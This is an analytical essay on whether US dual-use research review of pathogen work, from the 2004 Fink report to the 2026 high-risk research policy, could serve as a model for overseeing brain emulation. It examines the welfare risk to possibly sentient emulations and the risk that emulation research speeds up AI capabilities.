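# Dual-Use Research Review as a Model for Overseeing Brain Emulation

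## US dual-use review and brain emulation research in outline

Dual-use research can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. In the life sciences, the term covers work on pathogens and toxins that helps medicine but could also help someone spread disease. Much of biology could indirectly contribute to harm, so US policy has applied its requirements to a narrower class called dual-use research of concern (DURC). This is life sciences research whose results someone could misapply to do serious harm with little or no modification. Results include knowledge and techniques as well as physical samples, so a published paper can itself be hazardous. Policymakers also single out pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs), which experimenters have made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to evade immunity, so that they may seriously threaten public health. The main concern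 with these pathogens is that they could escape.

Brain emulation aims to build a computer model that reproduces what a particular brain does, by copying that brain's structure and the behaviour of its parts. The researchers are mostly neuroscientists, microscopists and programmers, and few of them ever handle a dangerous pathogen. The United States reviews certain pathogen research in steps: the investigator declares it, a committee at the institution assesses it, and the funder or a higher body decides. Emulation research carries its own risks, but no comparable review exists for them.

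### From the Fink report to the 2024 policy

The American debate took its modern form after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2004, a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, known as the Fink report. The committee listed seven classes of experiment that should be discussed before being carried out. It recommended that scientists do most of the screening themselves through universities' existing biosafety committees, with guidance from a national advisory board. The government created that board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, but imposed no general review requirement for several years.

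Two studies of H5N1 avian influenza changed that. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, had paid for both, and in 2011 and 2012 the studies set off a dispute over accidental release and whether journals should publish the results. In March 2012 the government told its funding agencies to search their portfolios for DURC involving any of fifteen listed agents and toxins. A second policy, in 2014, placed matching duties on the institutions that receive the money. Each had to have an institutional review entity (IRE), a committee of at least five members that assesses the institution's own projects.

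The argument about enhanced pathogens continued after the 2014 policy. That October, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) paused funding for selected "gain-of-function" studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Such studies give an organism a new or enhanced ability. An NIH institute then sent 18 letters to 14 institutions naming the projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The pause allowed time for a review of risks and benefits, and in January 2017 OSTP issued guidance on how departments should vet such work before funding it. The guidance is usually called P3CO, after "Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight". Only the Department of Health and Human Services wrote a review process to implement it. The Congressional Research Service also describes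 a dispute, after the COVID-19 pandemic, over a coronavirus project that NIH had supported in Wuhan. Critics held that the 2014 pause and the 2017 rules should have covered the project, while NIH concluded that it met the criteria of neither. Whoever was right, such disputes are more likely when the funder both interprets the definition and wants the research done.

The 2024 policy, which OSTP published in May, merged the rules on DURC and on enhanced pathogens into one framework with two levels. Category 1 projects went to the funding agency for review, and Category 2 projects also went to its parent department. The policy covered projects from the proposal onward. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) lists four earlier documents that the policy was to supersede and notes that it could classify more research as DURC than before.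 OSTP gave institutions a year to prepare and set 6 May 2025 as the starting date.

The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR) explained in an article on the new requirements that institutions looked mainly to NIH, which funds most of the research concerned. NIH published its plan to carry out the policy in January 2025. Ten days later, a new administration took office and told agencies to consider postponing any rule that had not yet taken effect.

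### The 2024 policy between May 2025 and July 2026

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order gave OSTP 120 days to "revise or replace" the policy, with stronger independent oversight, audits and enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that institutions with federal funding had by then already prepared to meet the old requirements.

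The 2024 policy remained federal policy until 20 July 2026, but from its second day in effect NIH, the largest funder, was not applying it. Some writers call the policy rescinded, but the official documents support only the claim that NIH rescinded its own notice for carrying it out. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), of 7 May, withdrew the January plan on the ground that the order's definitions and actions now superseded it. The same notice called the 2024 policy "proposed", although OSTP had issued it in final form a year earlier. The *High Consequence Research Oversight* page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, repeated the order's statement that agencies "will revise or replace" the policy. The 2026 policy also names the 2024 policy as the one it replaces, which suggests that the earlier policy had not already been abolished.

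In the meantime, NIH refused new applications for what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research. In a second *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 18 June, NIH ended support for such projects conducted by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight, suspended the rest, and said it would not consider requests for exceptions. Grantees had until 30 June to search their own work for projects that NIH had missed.

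The notices cover the research that the order defined but do not address DURC outside that definition. In March 2025 the Congressional Research Service had expected earlier White House policies to keep applying until the administration decided about the 2024 one, but neither NIH notice confirms that they did. For over a year, a laboratory with a DURC project outside the order's definition therefore had no clear federal statement of which rules governed it.

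### The 2026 policy and how much of it exists

The replacement was due in early September 2025 and came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, abandons the two categories. Its central class is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which federal agencies may not fund. Agencies may fund "potential DGOF" research once outside reviewers have determined that it is not DGOF. A separate part of the policy restricts research abroad. OSTP describes the change as a move from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. A project now qualifies by what it might bring about, whereas the 2012 policy started from named agents.

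For a potential DGOF project, the principal investigator (the scientist in charge) decides before applying whether it meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing. If the project may meet one, the investigator and the IRE write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency wants to fund the project, they add a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan, which sets out the safeguards under which the project may go ahead. The agency passes these to an independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single federal panel serving all funding agencies. The ITPRB makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable, and the agency then decides. The ITPRB is the main change, since under the earlier policies the department that funded the research also did the final review.

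The health department praised the policy, but Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, that the country should invest in safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research" that detects, prevents and treats illness (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

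Most of this system had yet to be set up when OSTP published the policy. Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to establish the ITPRB. They had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions, although an earlier passage of the policy allows 180 days for what looks like the same task. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up an IRE and name a contact officer. The first two deadlines have passed, but no announcement of the ITPRB's members or charter has come to light, nor has any agency guidance. A client newsletter that the law firm Jones Day (2026) published on 17 November describes the policy without mentioning either. This is weak evidence that the deadlines were missed, because an agency may convene a panel some time before announcing it. Still, what happened with the previous deadline gives no reason to assume that these were met.

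NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, keeps every project flagged as potential DGOF on hold until both the guidance and the review body are in place. Laboratories therefore cannot proceed even with projects that the new system might well approve, because the panel that would approve them may not exist yet. In any other field that copied this design, a requirement to wait for review would likewise act as a ban until there was a reviewer.

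### Brain emulation in four stages

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the field's founding document. It describes scanning a brain in detail and building software that models it closely enough to behave in essentially the same way. How much detail this requires is still an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom listed possible levels, from coarse models of whole brain functions down to individual molecules. Most researchers at their 2007 workshop guessed that the required level lay between networks of simple spiking neurons and models that include the chemistry inside each cell. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, reviews recording, wiring maps and simulation species by species.

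For oversight, it helps to divide brain emulation research into four stages: mapping, modelling, running and scaling. Most progress so far has been in mapping.

Mapping means scanning and recording a brain. Its main product is the connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. White, Southgate and colleagues published one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1986). A map of an adult fruit fly's brain followed only in 2024, when Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues charted some 139,000 neurons and about 50 million connections in *Neuronal Wiring Diagram of an Adult Brain*. The zebrafish larva, with roughly 100,000 neurons, is well suited to recording because it is small and transparent. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues built *ZAPBench* (2025) on the activity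 of more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish, whose wiring they also plan to trace. A mouse brain has around 70 million neurons, and only a fragment of it has been mapped. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published the wiring of about one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, together with recordings from some 75,000 of its neurons.

In the modelling stage, researchers turn the map into equations and fit them to data. The worm *C. elegans* shows how hard this can be. Its wiring has been public for four decades, but a wiring diagram leaves out how strong a connection is, often whether it excites or inhibits, and signals that pass between cells by other routes. Randi, Sharma and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded (*Neural Signal Propagation Atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). The responses often differed from what models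 based on the wiring predicted, partly because some signals travelled outside the wired connections.

The fly has proved easier to model than that result would suggest. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, in *A Drosophila Computational Brain Model Reveals Sensorimotor Processing* (2024), simulated more than 125,000 neurons of the fly brain. Every simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, lets the total leak away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The number of connections between two cells sets the strength of the signal, and the predicted transmitter chemical determines whether it excites or inhibits. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other cells would take part in feeding, and experiments on live flies confirmed many of the predictions. The model has no learning, hormones or background activity, so it is far from a copy of a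 fly, but it shows that the wiring carries much of the information for some reflex-like behaviours.

Running means operating the simulation as a whole, preferably with a body and surroundings to act on. For the worm, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrative Data-Driven Model Simulating C. elegans Brain, Body and Environment Interactions*, connected 136 detailed model neurons to a simulated body that wriggled towards a target. The most prominent claim came in March 2026, when the company Eon Systems released video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed and fed under the direction of a whole-brain model of the Shiu type, and presented it as an uploaded animal. The video showed a real coupling of brain model and body, but "upload" overstates it. The model leaves out the nerve cord, which controls the detailed movements of a living fly's legs, so separately built controllers had to turn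 the brain model's output into steps. Work on the fish mostly concerns prediction. The programs that researchers test on *ZAPBench* forecast the next seconds of recorded activity and do not emulate the animal.

Researchers can simulate brain tissue before they have a complete map of its wiring. In late 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese partners used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse cortex of about 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections. They built the model from general data on cell types and regional wiring, because no one has the connectome of a whole mouse brain. The simulation ran tens of times slower than real time.

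Scaling means copying an emulation, running it faster or emulating a larger brain. Hardly anyone has seriously begun this work. Copying is trivial because a simulation is a file, but speed and size depend on computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a human brain in real time would take about 10^18 operations per second with simple spiking neurons and about 10^22 with detailed electrical models. The biggest supercomputers passed the first figure in 2022 and remain far from the second. If the simple models suffice, the main obstacle to a larger emulation is the lack of maps and fitted models, and a breakthrough in scanning could abruptly shorten the later stages.

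An emulation, by definition, reproduces one particular animal, and none of these simulations does that. This is a reason to consider review now, while the systems are small, but it also means that any screening would have to rely on forecasts. Pathogen policy developed mostly in response to specific events, and emulation has had no event like the H5N1 episode to prompt a policy.

Current rules would not subject brain emulation research to dual-use review. Scanning a fly's brain is life sciences research in the broad sense used by the 2026 policy, so a laboratory seeking federal money for it must check the work against the DGOF definition. Such work will never meet the definition, because the definition concerns biological agents such as viruses and toxins.

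Two risks are reasons to review emulation research. Welfare risk is the chance that an emulation can suffer or be wronged by what people do to it. Capabilities spillover is the possibility that emulation research makes other AI systems more capable sooner. Spillover resembles DURC because the harm comes from results that spread. Welfare risk has no close parallel in pathogen policy, which protects people, animals, crops and the environment from pathogens and has never had to protect the pathogens themselves. No one appears to have published a proposal to put emulation projects through dual-use review, so the applications of pathogen policy in the following sections are illustrations. The question is which parts of the American system, from the investigator's declaration to the outside panel, could screen emulation projects for these two risks, and which work only for pathogens.

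## Harm to the emulation itself

An emulation has a welfare only if some of its experiences feel good or bad to it. Philosophers call the capacity for such experiences sentience. Hardly anyone doubts that a living mouse is sentient, but philosophers disagree about whether a faithful simulation of its brain would be, and no experiment can yet settle the question.

### Whether copying a brain copies its experience

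Functionalists identify a mental state with the role it plays. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes and that makes an animal pull away, guard the wound and avoid the place afterwards. A program whose parts play the same roles as the animal's neurons would then be in pain too, whatever hardware it runs on.

A common argument that an emulation could be conscious starts with replacing a brain piece by piece. A surgeon swaps one chunk for a device that receives and sends the same signals. The rest of the brain carries on as before, so the patient talks and acts as before. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff argues in *What Is a Mind?* that it would be absurd to suppose the experience had changed when all of this had stayed the same. If one replacement leaves experience intact, so does the next, until nothing biological remains. *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, an essay on the website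 Reducing Suffering, points out that someone who woke up with artificial neurons could not tell that they had them.

The patient's report of no change is poor evidence, because the device is designed to keep the patient's words the same whether or not anything else changes. Someone who thinks that experience depends on living tissue can accept that the patient's behaviour would stay the same and still reject the conclusion. Functionalists can reply that the patient's pain would then fade while the patient went on sincerely describing it, and that this is harder to believe than the conclusion.

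John Searle, the best-known defender of a biological view, thinks that programs only manipulate symbols and that brains produce minds through their biological powers. He thinks a simulated brain need not be conscious, just as a simulated storm need not be wet. In *Can Computers Think?* he rejects what he calls "strong AI", the position that the mind relates to the brain as a program relates to a computer. He points out that if this were right, a machine made of old beer cans and powered by windmills would have a mind as long as it ran the right program. An emulation copies far more of the brain's inner workings than the programs Searle had in mind, but it is still a program, so his objection applies to it.

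In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson speculates that quantum effects may make it impossible to copy a living brain exactly, whereas an emulation can be copied like any other file. Destroying a unique being might then be a graver wrong than deleting an emulation that has backups. This would matter for killing emulations, but it gives no reason to think that they cannot suffer.

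### Treating the copy like the original

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, proposed a rule for treating emulations when nobody knows whether they can feel. His *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) discusses virtual laboratory animals as well as human emulations. A faithfully emulated mouse will react when an experimenter pinches its tail, an example that Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* takes from the paper. Nobody can say whether the mouse feels the pinch. Hurting an emulation that can feel is a worse mistake than being needlessly gentle with one that cannot, and Sandberg's talk *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) concludes that it is better to be safe than sorry. He therefore recommends that researchers "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original", as quoted by the bioethics news site BioEdge, and treat it accordingly.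 Under this rule, researchers would not perform an experiment on an emulated mouse if it would be too painful to perform on a living one.

If reviewers treat an emulation like the animal it copies, they do not need to choose a theory of consciousness. They need to know only which animal the researchers copied and how people may treat that animal, which university committees already decide. Sandberg told Live Science that the analogy fails for death. Death is bad partly because it ends experience irreversibly, but an emulation that is deleted and restored from a backup loses only its memories since the backup.

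In a LessWrong discussion of the draft *Ethics of brain emulation*, one commenter found it hard to take seriously a paper on software suffering that never defines suffering. Another replied that the draft acknowledges the gap, and the draft does advise caution about both ascribing suffering to software and denying it. The rule also does not need a definition, because it relies on whatever judgement people have already made about the living animal.

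That borrowing causes a more serious problem. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, notes it in discussing the philosopher Susan Schneider's similar proposal to give possibly conscious AI the same legal protection as other sentient beings. Where the law leaves laboratory rats unprotected, equal treatment leaves the AI unprotected too. US rules on laboratory animal care do not protect fruit flies, so if Sandberg's rule were applied by reference to them, researchers could do anything to an emulated fly. It is also unclear which programs count as "emulated systems", and the fly brain model of Shiu and colleagues is a borderline case. If it counts, animal ethics would extend to a good deal of ordinary computational neuroscience, but if only faithful copies count, faulty ones would have no protection.

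### A moratorium until 2050

In *Artificial Suffering*, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) argues for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He starts from the premise that nobody should risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines could add to it enormously, because they might come to outnumber humans and suffer without people noticing. Metzinger calls this an "explosion of negative phenomenology", and counts the evolution of animals with nervous systems as the first one. Nobody can calculate the risk, he argues, because there is no good theory of consciousness, and none of suffering that applies to every kind of hardware, and "it is unethical to run incalculable risks of this magnitude". He also wants funding for research on the risk during the moratorium, and the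 results could end the moratorium early or extend it.

Metzinger also offers a provisional account of what suffering requires. The system must be conscious, and it must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a bad state as its own. Some of its states must have negative value for it, and those states must be "transparent", which means that the system cannot recognise them as representations and so cannot step back from them. On his account each condition is necessary, so blocking any one of them would rule out suffering. Designers of new AI systems could try this, but it is a poor remedy for emulation, because a copy without the animal's self-model or its capacity for bad states no longer reproduces the animal.

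Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, argues that the case for a ban rests on a category error. In a peer review, Shoji Nagataki says the paper objects to mixing factual assumptions with speculative ones, since a demand for real action needs more than a conceptual possibility. But Metzinger's argument assumes only that nobody knows whether conscious machines will arrive, or even whether they are possible, and precautions often address unproven harms. Still, calling a risk "incalculable" is a weak basis for choosing what to ban, since one could say the same of much other research. The concern about emulation is less speculative, because the animal that researchers copy may already be known to suffer.

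Birch objects to the ban's scope. Most AI researchers do not believe they are risking the creation of consciousness, so a ban on *knowingly* risking it would not cover them. Birch compares them to a drunk driver who thinks he is driving safely. If the ban dropped "knowingly," someone would have to say which research is dangerous, and nobody can. A ban that covered large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would apply to nearly the whole industry. This objection is much weaker against a ban on emulation alone, because Birch himself lists neuron-by-neuron emulation of a sentient animal among the few clear paths to artificial sentience.

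Metzinger acknowledges that research into artificial suffering might itself produce the first case of it. He also credits the writer Magnus Vinding with warning that a good theory of suffering would help malicious people cause it. This second risk makes welfare research dual-use in the ordinary sense, because the published knowledge could be misused.

### Emulated animals as candidates for sentience

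Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, wants precautions without a general ban. He calls a being a "sentience candidate" when the evidence establishes a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. Insects, zebrafish and mice qualify. The worm *C. elegans* does not, so a perfect emulation of it would not either, though Birch thinks the worm deserves further investigation. A complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of a fly, fish or mouse, acting in a virtual world or through a robot, would be a candidate if it showed the behaviour that made scientists take the living animal's sentience seriously. Birch expects researchers who succeed with a worm to move on to bigger brains. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, he imagined an "OpenFly" and an "OpenMouse" following the OpenWorm project.

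Birch accepts that sentience could conceivably depend on processes at a smaller scale than anything an emulation must copy to behave correctly. As an example of how much can happen inside one cell, he describes a single neuron in the worm that combines the position of the head with the strength of a smell to steer the animal. A model that leaves such processes out may fail to behave like the worm. Birch argues that a model that includes everything needed for the behaviour may realistically have recreated sentience as well, and that this is enough to justify precautions. His argument would not persuade a follower of Searle, who denies that the possibility is realistic, but it works for anyone who is unsure which side is right.

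Birch adds a "run-ahead principle", under which regulation should stay ahead of the risks that current technology poses and consider where the technology could credibly go. The website 80,000 Hours, in *Whole brain emulation*, finds some reassurance in the fact that researchers will probably emulate simple organisms long before humans, which would give society a warning, though too late for the emulated animals. *The Case for Emulating Insect Brains* (2018) advocates the research, but even it says that an accurate insect emulation may well have some form of consciousness and calls for ethical guidelines to be in place before anyone emulates a human brain.

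Birch proposes licensing researchers whose work creates even a small risk of producing a sentience candidate. They would sign up to a code of practice, which he suggests might require them to justify the work to an independent panel, report how many candidates they create, and immediately publish any behaviour that counts as a sign of sentience in animals. He models the scheme on the British system for animal experiments. Birch prefers licensing partly because emulations could replace some experiments on living animals, a benefit that would be lost under a ban. He concedes that the content of the code is uncertain while tests for sentience are so poor, and offers the scheme for public debate.

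Licensing might meet less resistance for emulation than elsewhere in AI. Birch sees little commercial value in emulating animals, and *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) observes that nobody yet has an incentive to discount the interests of emulations, because useful ones are not imminent. The paper favours delaying any AI system that would merit moral consideration, because aligning it with human aims would probably wrong it.

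### Where harm could first arise

Mapping a brain does not seem to harm an emulation. A connectome stored on a disk does nothing, so on any of these views there is nobody to harm. Mapping usually kills the animal, however, and Sandberg expects that accurate emulations will first need tests on living animals, according to Gizmodo's report of one of his talks.

Harm to an emulation could begin during modelling, before the system is finished. To fit a model, researchers run it, compare its activity with recordings, adjust it and run it again, perhaps many thousands of times. Most of these versions are wrong in some way. A network with too little inhibition tends to fall into runaway firing, and a mouse model could conceivably have pain pathways that never switch off. Without a working connection to a body, it could not flinch or flee, and the researcher would see only a bad fit to the data.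 Sandberg's comparison with the original animal is a poor guide here, because a faulty copy most resembles a sick or injured animal.

Many partial models probably lack something that suffering needs. A simulated patch of visual cortex has no pain system and, as far as anyone knows, no self to which pain could belong, so it would not meet Metzinger's conditions for suffering. The models most likely to suffer unnoticed are those that include most of a brain but work badly. No published model of a sentient animal is clearly in that group, although simulations of whole fly brains and an entire mouse cortex show that network size is no longer the obstacle to building one.

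Running an emulation could involve deliberate harm, because medical researchers may want to use virtual animals in place of living ones in studies of injury, addiction or hunger. A simulated mouse is useful for testing a painkiller only if it reproduces a mouse's responses to pain, and the better it does so, the stronger the case that it feels pain. Birch fears "an explosion of suffering" if researchers experiment on emulations without limit. Researchers could also deprive an emulated brain by accident, running it without a body or senses, or in a virtual world with no food, because nobody had built those parts yet.

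Emulations are easy to copy, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom stress in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, so any harm to one can be multiplied. A thousand copies of a distressed emulation, each running at ten times normal speed, would together live through 10,000 days, or about 27 years, in a single day. This total assumes that every copy counts separately, a question *Replication Ethics* (2017) examines, assuming for the sake of argument that human emulations are conscious. If identical copies counted only once, the total would fall to ten days. That would rarely apply in a laboratory, where researchers would usually make a thousand copies in order to do different things to them.

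### Why distress is hard to detect

A virtual fly or mouse cannot report how it feels, and if the model has no body, it cannot show this through behaviour either. The largest mouse simulation to date, run on the Fugaku supercomputer, has no behaviour, so Birch's behavioural test cannot be applied to it. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that the inability to assess what such systems experience increases the danger of the explosion of suffering that Metzinger warns about.

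An emulation's behaviour can mislead observers about whether it feels anything. Birch describes a "gaming problem" in large language models, which learn from human writing what people find convincing and can reproduce the signs of feeling without the feeling. He thinks the problem does not arise for neuron-by-neuron emulations, because an emulated fly has no information about what humans look for, so if it tends a simulated wound, observers should take this as seriously as they would in a living fly. This argument holds for behaviour that comes from the copied wiring, but it is weaker when modellers tune the system until its movements match those of real animals. The lifelike walking of Eon Systems' virtual fly, for instance, was little evidence about its brain model, because separate controllers produced the steps. A reviewer would need to know which behaviours the modellers built in.

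Because behaviour is unreliable evidence, researchers have turned to internal structure. In 2023 Butlin, Long and colleagues drew up fourteen indicators of consciousness from five scientific theories, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) recounts. One of these theories, global workspace theory, ties consciousness to a central store that many specialised systems compete to enter and that broadcasts its contents back to them. The team concluded that no existing AI system was conscious, but that nothing obvious prevented engineers from building one that had the indicators. They set out the method more formally in 2025. Campero's separate 2024 list covers indicators of experiences that feel good or bad, which is closer to what a welfare reviewer needs. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) groups indicators into five dimensions relevant to welfare and links them, through thresholds and degrees,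 to specific duties of protection.

Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, identifies two problems with turning lists of indicators into probabilities. First, nobody has independently established whether any artificial system is conscious, so nobody can check whether systems that score 30 per cent are conscious 30 per cent of the time. Second, the indicators come from living brains, and no separate evidence shows that they mean the same thing in a machine. This second problem is a form of the dispute between functionalists and Searle. Butlin and colleagues adopt functionalism as a working hypothesis, so their indicators cannot be evidence for it.

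The indicators therefore add little for a detailed and accurate emulation. The copy should have whatever computational features the mouse brain has, and using the indicators already assumes that such features bring experience with them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* argues that theories give different indicators because they describe the brain at different levels of detail. An emulation that copies the finer levels should also reproduce the coarser ones, so disagreement among these theories matters less for an emulation than for other AI.

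Indicators are more useful for partial and faulty models, where comparison with the living animal gives the least guidance. A reviewer could ask whether a model contains the feedback loops, broadcasting system or evaluation of good and bad states that theories of consciousness require. The modellers can often answer from their own design, whereas the developers of a language model may not know what it has learned to do internally. Reviewers could not calculate a probability of suffering from the answers, but they could distinguish a patch of visual cortex from a nearly complete brain with working pain pathways before anyone runs either.

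## How emulation research could speed up other AI

AI developers could use brain maps, recordings and models of neurons long before anyone has a working emulation, even if they have no interest in building one. This capabilities spillover would matter most if it let developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, before anyone knew how to make it safe.

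### What AI developers could take from brains

A brain learns from few examples, keeps learning throughout life and runs on about 20 watts, while today's AI systems need far more data and power. Emulation researchers have to work out part of how brains do this. The most valuable thing they could find is a learning rule, a rule for how the connections between neurons change with experience. Brains probably learn differently from most AI systems, which use backpropagation, in which a program measures the error in a network's output and works backwards to adjust every connection.

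Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk in which Mitya Chklovskii of the Simons Foundation proposed that each neuron acts as a feedback controller and learns from local signals, so that no error signal has to travel back through the network. He was explaining how to simulate neurons, but if he is right, AI developers might be able to train networks the same way.

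Developers could also borrow the way a brain arranges its parts, or copy a circuit that does a job with few cells. Without understanding how the brain works, they could still train a network to reproduce recorded brain activity, much as they train language models to reproduce text. The network might then pick up some of what the brain had learned.

Some supporters of emulation see this as a benefit. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* presents emulations as a tool for studying nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". 80,000 Hours is warier, noting in its profile that scan data could give researchers new insight into the brain and so help others build neuromorphic AI, which borrows from the brain without copying any particular one. Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that neuromorphic AI is less safe than other kinds. A faithful copy of a person would probably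 start out with that person's motives, whereas a neuromorphic system could have many human abilities and no concern for anyone.

### The argument that partial success does harm

Critics of emulation research can accept that a complete human emulation would be useful. It would begin with human values, and it could think faster than a living person and work on making other AI safe. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon made a case of this kind in joint work with Carl Shulman, although she did not think a world with emulations would be stable.

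The critics argue that solving nearly all of the problems would be very good, but solving between 5 and 95 per cent of them would be bad. They think a project that makes real progress will most likely end up in that range. To emulate a human brain, researchers must get many separate things right, including the behaviour of many types of neuron, the strengths of their connections and the slow chemical changes behind memory. They will solve the easier problems first. A network can become useful well before it has everything that makes a person decent, so abilities will probably come before values. AI companies are also better placed than neuroscientists to turn a half-understood mechanism into a product.

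Critics argue that machine learning makes this worse. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) accepts that nobody will be able to record everything in a large brain, so modellers will have to extrapolate from partial data. They could fill the gaps by training the unknown parts of the model until the whole performs well, as some modellers of the fly's visual system have done. With a human brain, it is much easier to train a model to perform well than to resemble a particular person. The result would be more capable and less human, and other developers could copy the method.

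Supporters have some ways around this, but none is easy. They could keep a project secret until it succeeded, but it would take many years and a large staff, and people who left for other jobs could take what they knew with them. They could leave out the slow processes by which neurons learn, but the emulation might then behave correctly for half a minute before drifting, and be unable to form lasting memories. Such a system would offer little that chatbots don't already provide.

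Researchers could try to copy a brain without understanding it. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Randal Koene, who founded the organisation to promote emulation, discussed the problem with Anders Sandberg and they concluded that emulation findings may not help AI research very much, because an emulation depends less on knowing the brain's algorithms than on measuring and reproducing its parts. But researchers cannot measure everything, so they have to decide which details matter, and that is hard to do without learning how the brain works.

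The critics' argument is weakest where it infers danger from partial success. The figures of 5 and 95 per cent are not measurements, and progress towards an emulation need not improve AI. A nearly perfect emulation of a worm would be a major achievement but would probably teach AI companies very little. The argument is much stronger for projects that aim to emulate mammals and include learning.

### Whether brain maps are safer than brain models

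Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make AI safer, defends connectomics, one part of the research, in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). He divides the brain into regions that learn and regions that steer. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is one of the learning regions, which run large, fairly uniform learning algorithms. The steering regions include the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain. These contain hundreds of specialised circuits for drives such as hunger and, he thinks, for the instincts that make people care about each other.

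He wants researchers to understand the steering regions first. If they decode the cortex first, developers will be able to build powerful learners without knowing how to make them compassionate. Almost all the neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms work on the learning regions, so he expects them to decode the cortex first by default. Connectomes could help change that order. In machine-learning terms, a map of the cortex mostly records a trained network's connection strengths and reveals little about the algorithm that set them. Researchers also already have a vast literature on the cortex and a map of a cubic millimetre of it. Few have tried to trace most of the small, unusual circuits in the hypothalamus, so cheap maps would add a lot there.

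Byrnes does not offer the same defence of emulation projects as a whole. He expects that anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it could already build brain-like AGI, and that someone would do that first. If researchers had complete human connectomes before they understood the learning algorithms, emulations and other brain-like AGI might arrive at about the same time. With strong secrecy and luck, there might then be a few years with emulations and no other brain-like AGI.

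His distinction is useful, but it is harder to apply to projects than to brain regions. A whole-brain map includes the cortex, and a laboratory that lowers the cost of mapping the hypothalamus also lowers the cost of mapping the rest of the brain. Whether the research is worth the risk depends partly on one's views about AGI. People who want to delay AGI as long as possible will object to even a small chance of speeding it up. Others, who think safety researchers will have to solve the safety problem soon anyway, may accept that chance to gain knowledge about human motives.

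An older argument also depends on the order of discoveries. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Less firmly, they thought it might also be safer for researchers to scan brains before fully understanding them, since society would then start with a larger population of emulations. Both claims mainly concern the dangers of emulation itself. Computers have become much faster since 2014, so the advantage of arriving early has shrunk.

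They also tentatively recommended open research and open-source software, provided the computers running emulations can be kept secure. But openness lets AI companies use the results, and at the 2023 workshop Lisa Thiergart of the AI safety programme SERI MATS stressed keeping technical insights confidential. Foresight Institute reports earlier concern that emulation neuroscience might advance AGI without helping safety, and says no consensus had emerged.

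### How much neuroscience has helped AI so far

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, published on the forum LessWrong, sorts twenty major innovations in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, by how much neuroscience influenced them. Two were strongly influenced: the neural network itself (1958) and the convolutional network (1989), an image-recognition design. Five have a weak connection to neuroscience, and thirteen have none, including backpropagation and the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

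Even the weak connections between neuroscience and AI can mislead, because an idea may have gone from AI to neuroscience. In temporal-difference learning, a program learns from changes in its own predictions of reward. Neuroscientists reported in 1997 that dopamine neurons behave in much the same way, but Richard Sutton had devised the algorithm nearly a decade earlier.

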